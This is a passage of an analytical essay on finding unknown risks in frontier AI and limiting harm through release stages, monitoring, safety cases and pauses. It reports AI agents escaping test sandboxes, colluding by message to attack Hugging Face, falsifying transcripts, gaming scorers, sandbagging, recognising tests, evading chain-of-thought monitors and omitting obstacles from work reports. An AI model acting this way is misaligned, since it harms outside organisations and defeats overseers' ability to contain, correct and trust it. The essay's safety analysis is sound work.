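Suppose the underwriters expect a scenario to occur once in 200 years and cost $400 million, which averages $2 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the scenario would include $0.5 million of that on average, so the estimated annual cost would be $1.5 million too low.

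This calculation compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate rather than with the true expected cost. If the real frequency is once in 20,000 years, the expected cost is $20,000 a year, and somebody who ignored the scenario would be much closer to the true figure than the underwriters. The basic model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but when an event has never happened, there are no actual losses to correct the estimates against.

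Carpenter and colleagues consider whether their process could exaggerate fear. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, so they separate the writers from the underwriters, who can decide that a frightening scenario has almost no chance of happening. If the underwriters are frightened too, the process could lead a regulator to ban something that is safe enough. This is most likely in the early rounds, when a single scenario has a large effect on the total. The process could also create overconfidence, because people who have worked through fifty scenarios may come to believe that little is left to imagine.

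The proposal is theoretical, and it suggests that the best test is to try it. A trial could start with past technologies, by giving writers only what people knew before a certain date and checking how many later accidents their scenarios covered. The writers would have to be unaware of what happened next, which is difficult to arrange. Even if the prices are wrong, the scenarios can be useful, because a good one includes points at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, and these suggest measures that a company or government can take now.

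### Ranking by survey and by consensus

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security. They invited 515 people and received ratings from 53, who were encouraged to rate only the areas they knew. For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. An area's promise score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

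Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first:

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

Only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, the average would have been 4.33 and the score about 18.4, putting the area sixth. Work on detecting previously unmeasured or hidden abilities, which is closer to a search for unknown unknowns, scored 18.59. That score depends less on any one person's rating because 16 people rated the area, more than rated any other.

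The fuel pool panel multiplied importance by gaps in knowledge, but the survey had no direct question about those gaps. An area can therefore score well in the survey because researchers understand it and know how to spend the money, while one that nobody understands may score low because nobody knows where to start. Unlike the panel's votes, the survey scores also reflected cost. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, partly because $10 million may be too little to make much difference.

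The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its summary groups research priorities by policy area but does not score them. One priority, listed under mental health and consumer protection, is fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. Another is developing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

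| | Fuel pool panel | O'Brien and colleagues | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 130 physical processes in two defined accidents | 105 areas of research | Research priorities for AI safety as a whole |
| Basis for ranking | Importance, quality of data, quality of models | Importance, progress that $10 million would buy | Agreement among contributors |
| Participants | 23 organisations | 53 people, who rated different areas | More than 100 contributors |
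| Discussion | Meeting between two votes | None | International conference |

Agreement among so many companies and countries can help governments decide what to fund, but a list without scores doesn't much help someone who can fund only one item. The survey gives scores, but different people rated different areas, possibly including their own. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether raters favoured their own work.

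A company could run something closer to a PIRT by choosing one system and one kind of loss. For the database agent, a panel could vote on what affects the number of records lost. Suppose it gives tired reviewers an importance of 0.8, with knowledge levels of 0.7 for data and 0.5 for models, and misleading summaries an importance of 0.7, with knowledge levels of 0.2 and 0.1:

Tired reviewers: 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.12

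Misleading summaries: 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.50

The summaries would get priority even though the panel considers them slightly less important. The company would need a separate ranking for each major use of its models, because reviewers may matter a great deal for a database agent and not at all for a chatbot that nobody supervises.

### New models and short histories

A fuel pool changes little in ten years, so the panel's votes stay useful for a long time. AI companies replace their models often, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI abilities abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A ranking made before such a change could be badly out of date afterward.

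One reply is that much of the surrounding system stays the same. The database agent's permissions, the approval screen and the backup schedule can stay in place through several changes of model, so an analysis of them can remain valid. Automated audits also take less work to repeat than a HAZOP that occupies six people for weeks, so a developer can run the same audit on every version and compare the results. The comparison is useful only if the audits are consistent. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording or set-up can greatly alter its results. Tests may also give a model fewer tools or less computing time than later users will, and so understate what it can do.

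The lack of comparable histories is harder to overcome. Even the records of 19 rocket families gave only weak support for any particular safety margin. Frontier AI has just a few years of incidents, many involving models no longer in use, and most of its safeguards are too new for anyone to know how often they fail. Carpenter and colleagues warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

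Advanced AI has a short history, but its past incidents are still useful. According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent ones. Kim similarly found that three famous disasters involved no true unknown unknowns. Companies can therefore reduce risk by closing gaps they already know about.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a steel press, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because its input often contains clues to this, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat.

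In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 collections. The best model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These models are now old. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann described models' tendencies to undermine human control, including awareness of being tested, as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

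A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability by performing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than it otherwise would. Either would undermine the statistics of failure-free trials. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate in tests is then only 1 in 5,000. The chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure rises from about 5% to:

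e^(−3,000/5,000) ≈ 55%

By the rule of three, a developer who saw no failures would claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. But a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass more than half the time.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, and can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. They can also look for internal activity suggesting that the model has detected a test, then suppress that activity and see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods guarantees that the model hasn't detected the test, and a more capable model may pick up clues that its testers have overlooked.

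Some researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues recommended exercises in which one team hides an ability in a model and another tries to find it. One respondent doubted that this would be enough. Testers may be able to confirm an ability they already suspect, but finding one that nobody expects could be much harder.

### Harms that appear only in use

Even a model that behaves identically in tests and in use can cause harm that tests do not show. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may seem pleasant in a ten-minute trial but reinforce a vulnerable person's false beliefs over several months. Other harms arise only when many agents act at once. For example, thousands of agents that reorder stock when prices fall could together cause a shortage, even though each is harmless alone. Developers mostly test models in isolation, and Ziosi and colleagues describe tests of many interacting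 agents as underdeveloped.

Casper and Mindermann recommend studying effects on mental health through real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as in clinical trials of medicines. Such a trial can detect a harm that nobody predicted if the researchers measure general outcomes, such as sleep or hospital admissions, as well as the problems they expect. It needs a comparison group and enough time, since a harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a three-month trial. The company may also replace the model before the trial ends.

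### Which problems need new science

Ziosi and colleagues went through each stage of risk management and sorted its open problems by what stands in the way. Several of them concern the search for unknown risks:

| Open problem | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks that come from a model's access, set-up and users, as well as from its abilities | Companies do not fully apply what people already know |
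| Identifying unknown risks and complex interactions | Established methods do not fit |
| Identifying possible events that have no precedent | Established methods do not fit |
| Judging how well safeguards work without a long record of use | Researchers do not agree |
| Keeping tests valid as models become more capable | Researchers do not agree |
| Linking information about use and harm after release | Established methods do not fit |

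They deliberately propose no solutions, and they caution that an area may have few listed problems because people understand it too poorly to describe them.

Companies can start on the first problem now. Before giving the database agent access to email, for example, the company can repeat its hazard analysis with the new connection added to the diagram. The second and third problems need better methods, but a company can commit to searching before anyone has perfected them. It could name the people responsible, set aside a share of testing time for open-ended work, plant flaws to measure what the testers miss, and publish how many new kinds of problem it finds in each round.

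## Limiting harm from advanced AI where gaps remain

A developer that searches hard for unknown risks will still miss some, so it also needs ways to limit the harm when a model does something nobody foresaw. Those measures were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused parts of their work, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

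### Safe states for four kinds of AI use

A press is safe when its ram stops. The equivalent for an AI model depends on what the model is doing.

A chatbot only produces text, so its safe state is to give no answer. It can do this immediately and without affecting its other replies. A refusal can still do harm, for instance when a parent asks what to do because their child has swallowed bleach, so it should at least say where to get help. If a fault made every copy refuse at the same time, all the organisations that rely on the chatbot would lose it.

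An agent in the middle of a task has a safe state only if somebody designed the task to have one. Suppose the database agent is moving customer records to a new system. If it deletes each record before writing the new copy, stopping at the wrong moment loses a record. If it writes the copy, checks it and then deletes the original, it can stop at any point and leave at most a duplicate record. Stopping the model also doesn't stop programs it has already started, cancel passwords it has copied or recall emails it has sent. The safe state therefore has to include cutting off the agent's access.

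Developers can stop a training run with little loss because they regularly save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But a model can do harm during training. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, often with real software, and gets rewards for success. Restoring an earlier copy removes only what the model has learned since that copy was saved, and it may be hard to tell which copy is early enough. In the run that contributed to the model behind the July incident, unauthorised communication between agents increased as training went on. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it.

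Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, it has no safe state to return the model to. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded or make people switch. It therefore has to put all its own protections in place before the release. It could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights later. But it would not learn from that trial what people can do by retraining the weights.

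### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each step. During research, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

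Staged release reduces the harm from unforeseen faults by limiting how many people encounter them. Suppose a model causes serious harm to 1 user in 10,000 each month, for a reason nobody has thought of. If the developer releases it to 10 million people at once, about 1,000 are harmed in the first month. With 1,000 users, the expected number is 0.1. But a release that small has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem within a month, and by the rule of three it would have to run for 30 months to have a 95% chance. Small stages reveal common faults, but the developer has to add users gradually to find rarer ones.

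*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use.

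The stages protect outsiders only if nothing leaks from one stage to the next. The Hugging Face attack came from the research stage, before any user had access to the main model involved.

A company can also shorten later stages as it gains confidence. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it calls Critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released a cheaper model at the same level to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in October, with the protections built for Astra. Astra's record supports that decision only if the two models behave alike.

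### Restricted functions, refusals and handovers

OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. This can prevent even misuse that nobody has imagined, provided that it requires the restricted functions, because a criminal without access can't use them against any target. The restriction doesn't help if ordinary functions are enough to cause the harm. It also depends on the access controls, since the model still has the restricted abilities and someone could use them by stealing a tester's account.

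One of those controls is refusal. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

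An attacker would also have to get past separate programs that check conversations for abuse. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. This gives some protection against new forms of misuse, though Astra also refuses more legitimate work. But refusal training starts from kinds of request that somebody has labelled harmful, and tests that repeat old tricks show only that those tricks no longer work.

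A system can also hand a request to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer. This resembles the switch to a verified controller in the simplex architecture, except that nobody has verified the second model in the same sense. A handover also needs a trigger, so if the first model doesn't flag a request as unusual, the request never reaches the safer model.

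### Margins below a capability threshold

A developer can set a capability threshold and require stronger safeguards before a model reaches it. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The policy calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

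The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no group of testers can get as much out of a model as the public will, so developers should set thresholds that allow for the gap. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. If users might eventually get twice as much out of it as the testers did, the developer should act when the testers reach 25%.

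OpenAI used a margin of this kind for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company confirmed the capabilities on 1 September. Waiting for confirmation would have meant three more weeks of work under weaker controls.

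The interval between tests also needs a safety margin. In 2023, OpenAI's draft framework required new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubled, while Anthropic's policy required them after a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that one important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase. A threefold increase might therefore be enough to change the risk, and a developer that tested only after a fourfold increase could initially miss the change.

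These margins allow for errors in measuring a listed ability. They do little to account for hazards outside the list, and a model can do serious harm before it reaches a threshold. The research model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not classed either as Critical. NASA's margin ratios are based on the record of earlier systems, but AI developers have almost no such record to base the size of a margin on.

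### What the July incident showed about isolation

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to limit what a program can affect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, show that several assumptions about this isolation were false. METR staff investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI.

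| Assumption | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Agents in the sandbox cannot reach the internet | They reached it and broke into outside systems |
| Agents on separate tasks cannot influence each other | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Repairing the known weaknesses makes it safe to resume | After repairs in early July, agents were communicating and reaching the internet again by 8 July |
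| An agent's transcript shows what it did | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated |

The figures on messages and transcripts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The first two assumptions failed together because the sandboxes shared an internal service with previously unknown flaws. More sandboxes of the same kind would not have helped, just as a fourth safety system in a flooded basement would not.

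The two reports give different explanations for the agents' behavior. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Removing solutions from the internet would address only the first motive, but a secure barrier between the agents and the internet would have stopped the attack in either case.

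METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not have records of all the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

In late May, a team at OpenAI observed message board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and they repaired the service and let the tests resume. As with the Davis-Besse warning before Three Mile Island, the knowledge did not reach the people making the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

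The company had also left its strongest safeguards out of these tests. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models use, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This second result is weaker evidence about future surprises, because the investigators had used lessons from the incident to make their monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

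Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and left. Others had similar doubts but carried on after another agent told them to. A model's own judgement can therefore stop some unforeseen harm, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard.

The tests also gave agents no good way to stop. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, and rewards them for doing so, much as Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for admitting that it did not know. An agent with this option doesn't need to know why a task is impossible, but it does need to recognise when to give up.

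Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes similar to the July incident in internal tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

### Limits on permissions and faster monitors

OpenAI responded mainly by reducing what a model can reach. By November, it held that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development needs stricter containment than a released product because it may not have finished its safety training.

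Of the measures in use, limits on permissions depend least on knowing the cause of the harm. An agent that cannot reach another company's computers cannot attack them, whether it is cheating on a test, following a criminal's instructions or making an honest mistake. But the limit itself may fail. When OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened environment, the agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and some escaped and reached the internet. After repairs, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

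Monitoring provides a second layer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

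OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. This rule suits unforeseen causes because nobody has to explain the behaviour before stopping it. But software can do a lot in an hour. The agents in July exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems, which would be faster but would also stop more harmless work.

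The released version of Astra also has a monitor that can interrupt a task. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be asked to review the action, while tasks run through other companies' software stop. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks, so customers need to design tasks that can stop halfway, as with the database agent.

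Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In October METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

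### What the companies paused

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ranged from one model's use by employees to training of all its most capable models:

| Period | What OpenAI paused | What it did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Employees' use of a model for long tasks | New tests, further training and monitoring of whole tasks |
| From late July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or had tools with internet access | A check of each kind of work, with changes where necessary |
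| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Attacks by teams of agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

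OpenAI's last pause in frontier model training began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also reports that a wider review since July led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Anthropic took a narrower approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because a company can stop its riskiest activities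 while continuing other training.

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Withholding a model protects users from all its faults, including those that tests have not revealed, but a company will withhold it only if the known faults are bad enough.

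OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It did about as well as the original Astra in most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar problem. The new model may still report more honestly than the shelved one, but OpenAI's stated reasons don't include a clear standard by which outsiders can judge either decision.

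### Safety cases before training continues

Developers have usually discussed safety cases as a condition for release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied them to development, including training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about safety cases for frontier AI is still at an early stage.

On 28 September 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities add new complexity.

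The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. They ask developers to do the following:

- Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Track whether models recognise tests, and set a level at which this blocks further work.
- Keep the program that awards rewards from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.
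- Let saved versions of the model attack the sandbox and its supporting services, after checking that this is safe.
- Store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- Monitor runs live, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert occurs.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before July, so an ordinary safety case could have cited those tests as evidence, but the models then found flaws that the tests had missed. Using each new saved version of a model to attack the sandbox would at least keep the testing up to date with the model's known abilities. The test could still fail if a version deliberately performed badly or a later one learned something new.

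The proposal could also shift the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that cold seals would fail, and they couldn't. Under a strict safety case rule, the people who want to continue have to show that their safety argument still holds. If agents that are supposed to be isolated start exchanging messages, one of the argument's claims is false and the run should stop, even if nobody can say what harm would follow.

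The rule would work this way only if the document named its assumptions and someone had the authority to enforce it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use by employees or customers. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group might review decisions with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reviewers outside the company would be a better check on assumptions that everyone inside it shares.

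### Whether to pause when the danger is unclear

The case for pausing is strongest when people have just learned that an important assumption was false. They don't yet know how wrong their picture of the system was, and the system can do more harm if it keeps running while they find out. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last one.

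OpenAI's record gives some support to longer pauses. In early July it repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing within days, and the attack followed. In September it stopped for 11 days and had agents search for unknown weaknesses. The two cases differ in other ways, and a few weeks without a disclosed repeat proves little. But the September search found several weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed open during training.

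A pause reduces risk only if the company uses it to make changes. Suppose resuming a run unchanged has a 3% chance of causing an incident that costs 1,000, for an expected loss of 30, while a pause costs 10. If the company changes nothing during the pause, it loses the 10 and still faces the expected loss of 30. The pause is worthwhile only if it leads to changes that remove more than a third of the risk. The conditions for restarting therefore matter more than the number of days. This also explains the doubt Axios raised in August about whether a temporary pause would be enough.

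Opponents of pausing point first to lost benefits. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Models like Astra can also help defenders find and fix security flaws, so a delay may leave hospitals and companies exposed to attacks for longer.

Another objection is that some knowledge comes only from use. OpenAI built a model for long tasks, and employees who used it discovered failures that tests had missed. A complete ban on using the model would have prevented those discoveries. But OpenAI learned from the failures because few people had access and it could stop their use of the model when something went wrong. The example supports small, reversible trials but only weakly supports continuing at full scale.

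Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilateral pauses in February, mainly over competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this is that when a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. But every company can regard itself as the careful one, and the pledge then lapses when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

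How much this objection matters depends on where the harm would come from. A pause by one company may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and OpenAI expects openly released models to match those in the July incident soon. A joint slowdown would do more, and both companies have said it would make sense to pace development. But a pause by one company prevents its own agents from escaping its computers, as they did in July, for as long as the pause lasts, whatever its competitors do.
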